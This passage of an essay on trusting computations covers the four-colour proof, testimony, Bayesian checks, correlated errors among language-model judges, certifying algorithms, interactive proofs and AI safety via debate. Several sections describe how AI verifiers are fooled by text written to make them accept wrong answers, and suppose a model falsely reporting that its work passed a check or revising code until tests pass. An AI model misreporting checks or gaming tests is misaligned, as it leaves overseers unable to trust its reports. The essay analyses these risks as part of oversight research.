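Durán and Formanek also require the methods for assessing reliability to be reliable themselves. For instance, a simulation that starts from random arrangements is untrustworthy if its random-number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek do not say where this chain of justification ends, and the same question applies to programs that check proofs.

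### The four-colour proof

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that relied on an opaque computation, and mathematicians had to decide whether to accept it. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border have different colours.

The proof supposes that some maps need a fifth colour and considers one with the fewest regions. If a region in this map had only three neighbours, we could shrink it to nothing, colour the smaller map that remains with four colours, and then put the region back in a colour that none of its neighbours uses. The map would then need only four colours, so it cannot contain such a region. Appel and Haken drew up a list of more complicated arrangements of regions, well over a thousand in all. They showed that the map must contain at least one arrangement on the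 list, and that each arrangement leads to the same kind of contradiction. A computer spent more than a thousand hours on the second part, which nobody could have repeated by hand.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the four-colour proof made mathematics partly empirical. He held that mathematicians can survey a traditional proof, meaning they can go through it and see that each step follows. Nobody can survey the computer's part of this one. Mathematicians accept it because they believe that the machine worked and that its program was correct, and those beliefs rest on experience. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote Tymoczko's conclusion that mathematicians can know the theorem "only a posteriori," meaning from experience, as in the natural sciences.

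Tymoczko also imagined Martian mathematicians who had among them a genius called Simon. After proving many important theorems in the usual way, Simon begins to announce results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same form, except that people have good evidence that computers are reliable. The story fits even better with an AI model that announces theorems without proofs, because the Martians had only Simon's word, whereas other people could read and rerun Appel and Haken's computer program.

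Tymoczko was right that nobody could survey the computer's work, but a proof that people can survey may still be wrong. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem short enough for an ordinary journal article. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), mathematicians accepted it for over a decade before someone found the flaw. Greiffenhagen cites a 1935 list of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians.

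*The role of testimony in mathematics* (Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen, 2020) reports that many mathematicians will not use a result whose proof they have not checked until several experts say they have checked it. Anyone who relies on those experts relies on experience of how careful they are. If that reliance makes a theorem empirical, much of mathematics was already empirical before computers.

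### Burge's reply

In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge argued that relying on a computer does not mean a person's knowledge is only empirical. Knowledge is a priori if its justification does not depend on experience, even if the person needed experience to acquire it. Someone working through a 200-line proof has to remember line 10 when they reach line 200. Their memory can fail, but the 200 lines do not include the premise that it is working.

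Burge calls a process like this purely preservative. It only keeps an earlier thought available and, he writes in a passage quoted in Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, "constitutes no element in a justification." Burge argued that hearing someone state a result can work in the same way, and he later extended this view to computer-aided proof, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*. Like Reid, he thought that people may accept what they hear unless they have stronger reasons not to. He reasoned that an intelligible statement is normally a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend towards the truth.

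The comparison with memory is a strong objection to Tymoczko, because every long proof relies on memory. But memory preserves steps that the reader once understood, and nobody ever understood each of the computer's steps in the four-colour proof. Burge can answer that a source may hold the justification on the reader's behalf, much like Hardwig's idea of knowing vicariously. Malmgren disputes that testimony can give a priori knowledge. Secco and Pereira (2017) argue that some of the apparent problems disappear once we distinguish proofs from experiments more carefully.

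Burge's default is also weaker for language models than for people or ordinary calculating programs. Training makes a model's sentences intelligible whether or not they are true, so intelligibility alone is poor evidence that an argument is correct. Contrary to Burge's default, the Lean manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones.

Burge's argument concerns the kind of justification a reader has, not its strength. Burge and Tymoczko could agree that a calculation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and still disagree about whether a person who accepts it has a priori knowledge. Neither philosopher offers a way to work out the chance of error for a reader who wants to know it.

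### Trusting something and trusting the producer

Even if everyone has to trust something, it doesn't follow that they may as well trust the model, because every reader could trust something else. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, supports the idea that trust is unavoidable, arguing that a basic kind of trust enters all our ways of gaining knowledge, not only testimony.

Euler's factors, like those in the introduction, are a counterexample. A reader who checks them by multiplying 641 by 6,700,417 relies on their eyesight, memory and the rules of arithmetic, but not on Euler.

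In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq. A reader who accepts that proof still has to trust Coq's kernel and the machine that runs it, but no longer has to trust the program that Appel and Haken used for the original proof.

Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, holds that trusting ourselves does not force us to trust other people, and that our grounds for trusting them are usually empirical. This view opposes the argument that we have to trust our own minds and so, to be consistent, must trust other minds that work in similar ways. That argument would also be difficult to extend to a model, because someone would first have to show that the model works enough like our minds.

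Hardwig's position allows for verification. He thought that a sufficiently talented person might avoid relying on any given expert, though nobody could avoid relying on all of them, and he wrote, "I can and do choose where to establish my intellectual autonomy." He also observed that an expert's bias matters less to other experts than to laypeople, because other experts can test the argument. A layperson who can check a particular claim has the same advantage for that claim, without years of training.

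A check depends on the producer if it would accept false claims more often with the worst possible producer in place of the actual one. A check by multiplication would not, but a model's review of its own work might, because replacing the model also replaces the reviewer. For some claims, no check of the artifact can replace trust in the producer. Readers of the physics paper Hardwig discusses could recalculate every figure in it, but they would still have to take the team's word for the energy of the beam.

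## When a check counts as independent evidence

Most checks fall somewhere between multiplying two factors and asking a model to review its own work. For example, a second model might read a proof, or a program might have to pass a set of tests. Readers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a pass should change their estimate, and how much of the result still comes from trust in the producer.

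### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 90% chance is odds of 9, and a 50% chance is odds of 1. When an artifact passes a check, the reader should update the odds as follows:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of a pass if the claim is true) / (chance of a pass if the claim is false)

The prior odds are the reader's odds before the check, and the posterior odds are those after it. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio, and its denominator is the false-acceptance rate. In the introduction's pile of numbers, the prior odds were 1 and the likelihood ratio was 90% / 10%, or 9. The posterior odds were therefore 9 to 1, which is the same 90% that counting gave.

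The producer's reliability determines the prior odds. If we know that a model correctly answers 90% of problems like this one, the prior odds that its answer is right are 9 to 1. The check determines the likelihood ratio used to update those odds.

Suppose two checks each pass 98% of true claims. Check A, a second model much like the producer, passes 30% of false claims, while Check B passes 0.1%.

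| Chance that the claim is true before the check | After a pass from A | After a pass from B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.7% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 76.6% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.2% | 90.8% |

These figures are illustrative, but 30% is realistic for a model used as a check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems.

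A pass from A multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 3.3, so the reader's conclusion depends mainly on what they already thought of the producer. A pass from B multiplies the odds by 980. If a producer is right only 1% of the time, about 3 of every 100 claims that pass A are true, compared with about 91 of every 100 that pass B.

The producer still matters under B. Among claims that pass, those from the worst producer in the table are false about 800 times as often as those from the best. A reader can know B's error rate without knowing anything about the producer, but still needs the prior to work out how sure to be. To be 99% sure of a claim with a 1% prior, the reader would need a check that passes only about 0.01% of false claims. A check's independence from the producer is therefore a matter of degree. It is complete only when the check passes no false claims, because a pass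 then establishes any claim with a prior above zero.

### Arguments and authority

Reading an argument is also a way of checking a claim. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a famous geologist and a teenager with a long arrest record, who each make a surprising statement about rocks. Knowing only who is speaking, a listener gives the geologist's statement a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. Both then present equally good technical arguments, and the listener confirms the references. The geologist's fame should now count for little or nothing in the listener's judgment of the two statements.

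Probability theorists call this effect screening off. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery while it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they know instead that the sprinkler is running, they should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night shouldn't change that estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

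An expert's opinion is connected to the truth in a similar way, through the evidence that convinced the expert. For a reader who has all of that evidence and can assess it,

P(true | argument, expert) = P(true | argument)

The vertical bar means "given." Once the reader knows the argument, the expert's endorsement adds nothing.

Yudkowsky does not think this ever holds perfectly in practice. A good expert is more likely to know about counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging an informal step may take decades of experience. The equation also assumes that the reader can follow the argument. In 2024, a commenter on the essay pointed out that audiences often believe they can follow a technical argument when they can't, which helps persuasive cranks win debates against experts.

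The odds formula shows that authority matters less when the reader is better at catching errors. Suppose a reader accepts 95% of sound arguments and 20% of flawed ones. After accepting both arguments about rocks, this reader should be 98% sure of the geologist's statement but only 35% sure of the teenager's. If the reader accepted only 0.1% of flawed arguments, both figures would be above 99%.

### Three conditions for an independent check

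These calculations are only as good as the false-acceptance rate that goes into them. A check gives independent evidence about a claim if it meets three conditions:

1. Its false-acceptance rate holds for any producer, including one that selects errors that will pass.
2. Its errors do not share causes with the producer's errors.
3. The producer does not control what the check examines or how anyone reports the result.

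Selection is a problem because researchers usually measure false acceptance as an average over whatever errors turn up. If a producer makes 1,000 wrong attempts and each has an independent 0.1% chance of passing B, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. A coding agent that keeps revising its program until the tests pass selects in the same way, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. Retrying does no harm if the false-acceptance rate is zero, so an agent can safely submit proofs to a sound kernel any number of times.

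A model used as a verifier can do much worse on errors selected to fool it than its average performance suggests. *Checking the Checkers* reports tests in which researchers wrote text specifically to get such verifiers to accept wrong answers. Meta's Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of the wrong answers on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows a model to act as the checker only if its chance of passing a false claim is limited, whatever strategy the producer uses. A low average error rate doesn't guarantee this, because a check could pass 0.1% of false claims overall and still pass one particular false claim every time.

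A limit that holds for every producer already allows for shared causes of error, so the second condition matters when the reader has only an estimate from tests. Suppose the 30% figure for check A comes from errors that people planted in correct proofs. If the producer relies on a false lemma that A also learned in training, A might pass 80% of the producer's own errors. A pass would then raise a 50% estimate only to 55%. Artificial errors are common in such tests. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a verifier that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, but researchers had made the wrong answers by corrupting data.

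Even an excellent check is much weaker evidence if the reader learns the result from the producer. Suppose a model runs check B itself and falsely reports a pass 1% of the time when its work fails the check. The false-acceptance rate of a reported pass is then about 1.1%, and a 1% estimate rises to 47% instead of 91%. The reader can avoid this by running B themselves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) similarly calls an AI system's success verifiable only if people can check it using evidence from outside the model's account.

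Control over what gets checked can be just as damaging. A model that writes the tests for its own program can leave out the cases it handles badly, and a producer who chooses which part of a long report an auditor reads can steer the auditor away from the mistakes. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a possible example from medicine. A 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits but only 5% of the studies funded by drug companies. Some of this gap could be innocent, for instance if companies mainly fund studies of drugs that already look promising, but a reader who sees only the published conclusions can't tell how much.

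### Experts who follow one another

If one check is too weak, a reader can add more. Goldman asks when a second expert's agreement should make a novice more confident. Let X mean that one expert asserts a claim H, and let Y mean that another expert asserts it too. The likelihood ratio for both assertions together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

Suppose X is a guru and Y is a follower who repeats everything the guru says. Once the guru has asserted H, the follower will assert it whether or not it is true, so the right-hand fraction is 1/1. The follower's agreement adds no evidence for H, and neither would the agreement of a thousand more such followers. The result is the same if the follower repeats only 80% of what the guru says, as long as that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

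A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert might reach the conclusion separately, like another eyewitness to the same event. Or they might start from the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first expert never considered, and find that those objections fail.

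John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts are independent unless there is evidence that they are not. Goldman replied that this is a poor default, because the same third parties very often influence people in the same field. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement is sometimes informative. If the follower compared ten gurus and chose the one with the best record, the choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable. Zach Barnett focuses on whether a novice could have predicted the agreement. If the novice could have been certain in advance that twenty people would agree, their shared opinion is worth only as much as one person's.

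The same problem arises when models check each other's work. If six copies of check A made independent errors, a pass from all six would multiply the odds by about 1,200, which is stronger evidence than one pass from B. But if every copy wrongly passes the same 15% of false claims, the false-acceptance rate can't fall below 15%, however many copies are used. Their passes could then never raise a 1% estimate above about 6%.

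### Shared errors among programs

The voting programs that Butler and Finelli warned about also depend on errors being independent. Knight and Leveson had already tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

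Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with only about 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle is 180 degrees when measured at the middle point and zero when measured at an end point, and more than one student forgot that both cases can arise. Two programs with this fault failed 231 times and 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Recruiting students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both.

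Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. They suggested some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They cautioned that their result came from one task and short programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and that it did not show voting to be useless. Supporters of voting criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

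In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests and were then run on the million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of these, whereas about 115 such joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

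Voting still helped considerably. Single programs failed an average of 387 tests, while groups of three using majority vote failed an average of 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. A second opinion can therefore be useful even when it shares some errors with the first.

### Shared errors among models

Language models have more in common than the students did, since many of them learn from overlapping text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions with four options each, pairs matched 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another set of questions, most of them with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models matched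 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option in a question is often more tempting than the others. The producer's and checker's errors would still not be independent, because the same feature of the question would have misled both.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company, design and size. When one model grades another without an answer key, a judge that makes the same error as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. In the study, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure error rates separately for each pair of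 judge and model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to separate similarity from accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, even if their errors are independent. A fair measure of similarity therefore has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

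If the two models actually agree in this sense on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to include the models' confidence in each option.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model 41%.

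Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The study did not establish the cause of the correlation, and it measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong on the same cases 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If two judges were each wrong 8% of the time, that would mean both would be wrong in about 5% of cases instead of 0.6%.

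Hossain and colleagues convert such overlaps into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In this formula, n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives about 1.4. This figure summarizes how much independent information the judges supply, but Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

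Large panels do little better by this measure. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine is worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a panel of 32 was worth only about two. Replacing some of its strongest models, which duplicated each other, with individually weaker ones could improve that panel.

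Variety doesn't always improve the final answer, though. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones, the equivalent number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three models from different companies did better than either panel, at 93.3%, because each was so accurate.

Mistakes in the answer key could exaggerate these correlations. When the key is wrong on a question, every judge who gives the right answer will appear to make the same error, and accurate judges will do this most often. Suppose 5% of the key's 400 answers were wrong and the three judges otherwise made independent errors. Their measured correlation would be about 0.56, the same as Hossain and colleagues found. They tested random mistakes in the key and found little effect, but they used ten weaker judges, whose own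 errors were far more common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, but its data could not separate several possible causes, including disagreement among the human raters.

A faulty answer key cannot explain every shared failure, because the programs in the interceptor experiments failed together for reasons that people could find in the code. Hossain and colleagues advise anyone who uses a panel of models to first measure its accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples. Someone has to find the correct answers to those examples without relying on the panel, and the measurements apply only to claims similar to the examples.

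## Certificates that hold whoever produced them

For some checks, we can prove a limit on the error rate that holds for every producer, instead of measuring the rate on examples. These checks often need a certificate, which is extra material the producer delivers with the result. The factors in the introduction are a certificate for the claim "this number is composite."

Without a certificate, a reader who doubts an answer has to find the mistake or redo the work. A certificate moves the burden of proof to the producer, which has to supply something that passes the check. If it can't, the reader may reject the answer without knowing whether it is wrong.

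### Soundness and completeness

Let V be a check that reads a claim x and a certificate w, then accepts or rejects. We want V to have two properties:

- **Completeness:** if x is true, V accepts (x, w) for some w.
- **Soundness:** if x is false, V rejects (x, w) for every w.

"Every w" covers anything any producer could write, even a dishonest one that has read V's code and has unlimited time. Completeness requires only that a good certificate exists, so a particular producer may still fail to find it. Either property is easy to get alone, since a check that rejects everything is sound and a check that accepts everything is complete.

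Some checks make random choices or put questions to the producer. For these, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define soundness with a small allowed error s. If y is a wrong answer to the question x, then

for every producer P, Pr[V accepts (x, y) after questioning P] ≤ s

This is a false-acceptance rate for the worst possible producer on the worst possible question. V must also do less work than an honest producer, or the reader could compute the answer instead.

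### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that deliver a certificate with every answer. Its opening example is a program that takes a graph, which is a set of points called nodes with lines called edges joining some of them. The program decides whether the nodes can be coloured with two colours so that the two ends of every edge have different colours.

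Suppose a school has five exams, A to E, and two time slots, morning and afternoon. An edge joins two exams if some student takes both, and the edges are A–B, A–C, B–D and C–E. A program puts A in the morning, its neighbours B and C in the afternoon, and their neighbours D and E in the morning. It outputs this timetable, which anyone can check by confirming that each of the four edges joins exams in different slots.

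Now suppose a student takes both D and E, which adds the edge D–E. The program assigns the slots as before and finds a clash, because D and E are both in the morning. It then traces D's slot back to B's, E's to C's, and both of those to A's. Together with the new edge, these links form the cycle A–B–D–E–C–A, which the program outputs as a certificate that no timetable exists.

The cycle proves this because if A is in the morning, B must be in the afternoon, D in the morning, E in the afternoon and C in the morning, but C clashes with A. The same contradiction arises if A is in the afternoon, and in any cycle with an odd number of edges. A reader only needs to understand why an odd cycle rules out a timetable and confirm that the five edges are real and form a closed loop. They don't need to know that the program can always find such a cycle when no timetable exists.

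Sorting exams into two slots is easy, so this certificate saves little work compared with one for factoring. Its benefit is that the reader no longer has to trust the program. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to favour certificates after a bug in their software library's test for whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges. By 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms.

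### Freivalds' check

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan had earlier studied how to check ordinary programs, which output an answer and no certificate. A well-known check of this kind, which the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, tests whether a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B. (A matrix is a grid of numbers.) Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' check avoids this:

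1. Toss a coin n times to get a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. Separately, multiply C by r.
3. Accept if the two final columns are the same.

Each round takes at most 3n² multiplications. A correct product always passes. For an incorrect one, take this 2 × 2 case, where the last entry of C should be 50:

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8         43 51
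```

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The four choices of r are equally likely, so one round catches this error half the time. It does at least as well for any wrong product of any size. If C has a wrong entry in column j, we can sort the possible choices of r into pairs that differ only in the j-th number. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes A(Br) and Cr by different amounts, so they can't be equal for both members of a pair, and at least half of the choices expose the error.

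After k rounds with fresh coin tosses, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for k = 20. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, 20 rounds take at most 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

The limit depends only on the reader's coin tosses, so it holds however the errors arose. But the producer has to commit to C before the reader tosses the coins. If the producer could predict that r would be (1, 0), it could submit the wrong product above and pass every time. Repeated attempts raise the chance that a wrong product is accepted, but extra rounds lower it. With 40 rounds, a producer that submits a million wrong products has less than a one in a million chance of getting any of them accepted.

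### Interactive proofs

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff extended the idea of a proof to include conversations. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes the setting, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that has limited power but can choose its questions at random.

For example, suppose a prover claims that two graphs are really different, meaning that no renaming of the nodes turns one into the other. If the claim were false, someone could prove that with a suitable renaming. Nobody knows a short certificate for the claim itself that works for all pairs of graphs, but the verifier can test it with questions:

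1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the names of the nodes and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph the verifier chose.

If the graphs differ in more than their vertex names, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the verifier shuffled. If they differ only in those names, the shuffled graph contains no information about which one the coin flip selected, so the prover can only guess. A prover who falsely claims that the graphs are different has less than a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row.

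The answers convince the verifier, but they shouldn't convince someone who only reads a record of them. Anyone could fake the record for two identical graphs by tossing the coins themselves and writing down the right answers. The record is good evidence only for a reader who knows that the prover could not predict or see the tosses. An AI system's report that it passed such a test therefore can't replace asking it the questions.

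In other protocols, which *State of the Art Report* (2023) calls public-coin, the prover sees each random choice, but only after sending the message that the choice tests. The Fiat–Shamir technique replaces the verifier's questions with ones computed from the prover's own messages, so that people who took no part in the exchange can check the record. According to *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014), the record can then be trusted only if some computation is hard for the prover.

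Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs cover exactly the class PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. The prover's work can still be infeasible, so later researchers designed "doubly efficient" proofs for narrower classes, in which the prover's work is also manageable.

An interactive proof can even hide the argument from the people checking it. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains how someone who has proved the Riemann hypothesis could convince experts of this. The experts could become as sure as they liked by repeating the protocol with fresh encrypted messages, but they would learn nothing about the proof except an upper limit on its length.

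### Proof-carrying code

George Necula applied certificates to programs from strangers in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The recipient publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read only the memory assigned to it. The producer sends a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Before running the program, the recipient's computer does the following:

1. It works out from the program's text a logical condition that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
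2. It checks that the proof establishes that condition.

Suppose the program is allowed to read a list of ten entries, numbered 0 to 9. It reads entry i only after testing that i is at least 0 and less than 10. The condition is then "every whole number that is at least 0 and less than 10 is one of 0 to 9," which is easy to prove. If someone deletes the test that i is less than 10, the condition becomes "every whole number that is at least 0 is one of 0 to 9." This is false, so no proof of it can pass a sound check.

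The recipient derives the condition from the program it receives. If somebody tampers with the program on the way, the check will fail unless the altered version also obeys the policy. A digital signature instead shows who sent the program and leaves the recipient to decide whether the sender is reliable. A Lean proof is a certificate in the same sense as Necula's proofs.

### Models that prove their answers

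Amit and colleagues propose training language models to supply certificates. They distinguish the soundness of the check from a model's verifiability, which is how often the model's certificates pass the check on a stated range of questions. Verifiability is an average, so it helps predict whether the model will be useful, but a user judging a single answer needs soundness, which holds for every question and every model.

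They tested the idea with a small model that finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. This is the largest whole number that divides both. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the numbers −1 and 3 can serve as a certificate because

(−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6

The check confirms this sum and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so it can't be larger than 6. The soundness error is therefore zero.

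| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted certificates | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and certificates with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

A user who insisted on a certificate would never accept a wrong answer from the model in the second row, but would reject almost 40% of its answers, nearly all of them correct. The model in the first row is wrong only 0.2% of the time, but its output doesn't show which answers are wrong.

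Training one model to be both correct and easy to check can make it worse at finding answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes keeping one model as the solver and training a second to rewrite the solver's solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. The paper's definition of checkability doesn't require a model to be correct on every problem, because a model that fails on some can still give good proofs on others.

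These guarantees depend on the verifier being a program that someone has analysed. If a false claim survives each round of questions with probability q, independently of the other rounds, it survives T rounds with probability qᵀ. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that the guarantees don't automatically hold when the verifier is a language model. Freivalds' check uses new random bits in each round, so each round has a new chance of exposing an error, but a language model that doesn't understand a flaw may miss it in every round.

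Certificates can also support a claim about a model's average performance, provided the auditor gathers fresh questions. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies an auditor who doesn't trust the model's owner. In a simple version, the auditor draws the questions, the owner scores all the model's answers, and the auditor rescores a random sample. If the owner has inflated the average by 5 percentage points, at least 5% of the reported scores must be false, and 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding one.

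To detect an error of size g, the auditor needs to score only about 1/g answers but still has to collect about 1/g² questions. Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of interaction with the owner can reduce the number of questions much below that, unless the rate is close to 0% or 100%. The certificate covers only questions from the same source.

A valid certificate may also prove a claim that the reader cares less about. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes a "proof of inference," which establishes that a particular model produced a given output from a given input. A customer could use this to confirm that a company ran the model it promised, but the output may still be wrong.

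### Debate between models

All of these certificates need a claim that a program can test, or at least an agreed way to score each answer. *AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for harder claims. One model defends a claim and another attacks it, and they keep narrowing the dispute until a human judge can settle what remains. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The attacker says that one function returns the wrong value, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the program uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

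This method can fail if the attacker knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that a 200-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can use a fast test to learn that the number is composite, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To identify a range that contains one, he would have to do the kind of search that took decades of computer time for RSA-200. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

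In prover-estimator debate, Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim made by Alice, the prover, is true. He doesn't have to find the flaw in her argument. Alice then chooses one subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong he was, and human judgement replaces his estimates at the end.

In the example, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she will probably pick a range without it, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, his estimates will be off by about one point. So she earns very little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

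Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove guarantees for this protocol under several assumptions:

- The human judge is right about the small questions at the end.
- Alice can find a stable argument for a true claim, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts.
- She knows the answers to the subclaims she uses.
- Bob can use somewhat more computation than Alice. The amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step, so each step must have only a few.
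- Training leads both models to play the game well.

If Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol tends to reject her claim even if it is true. Bob's protection against false claims doesn't require stability, but it holds only on average over a range of questions, so Alice might still win with a particular false claim. The proof needed repair because an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly.

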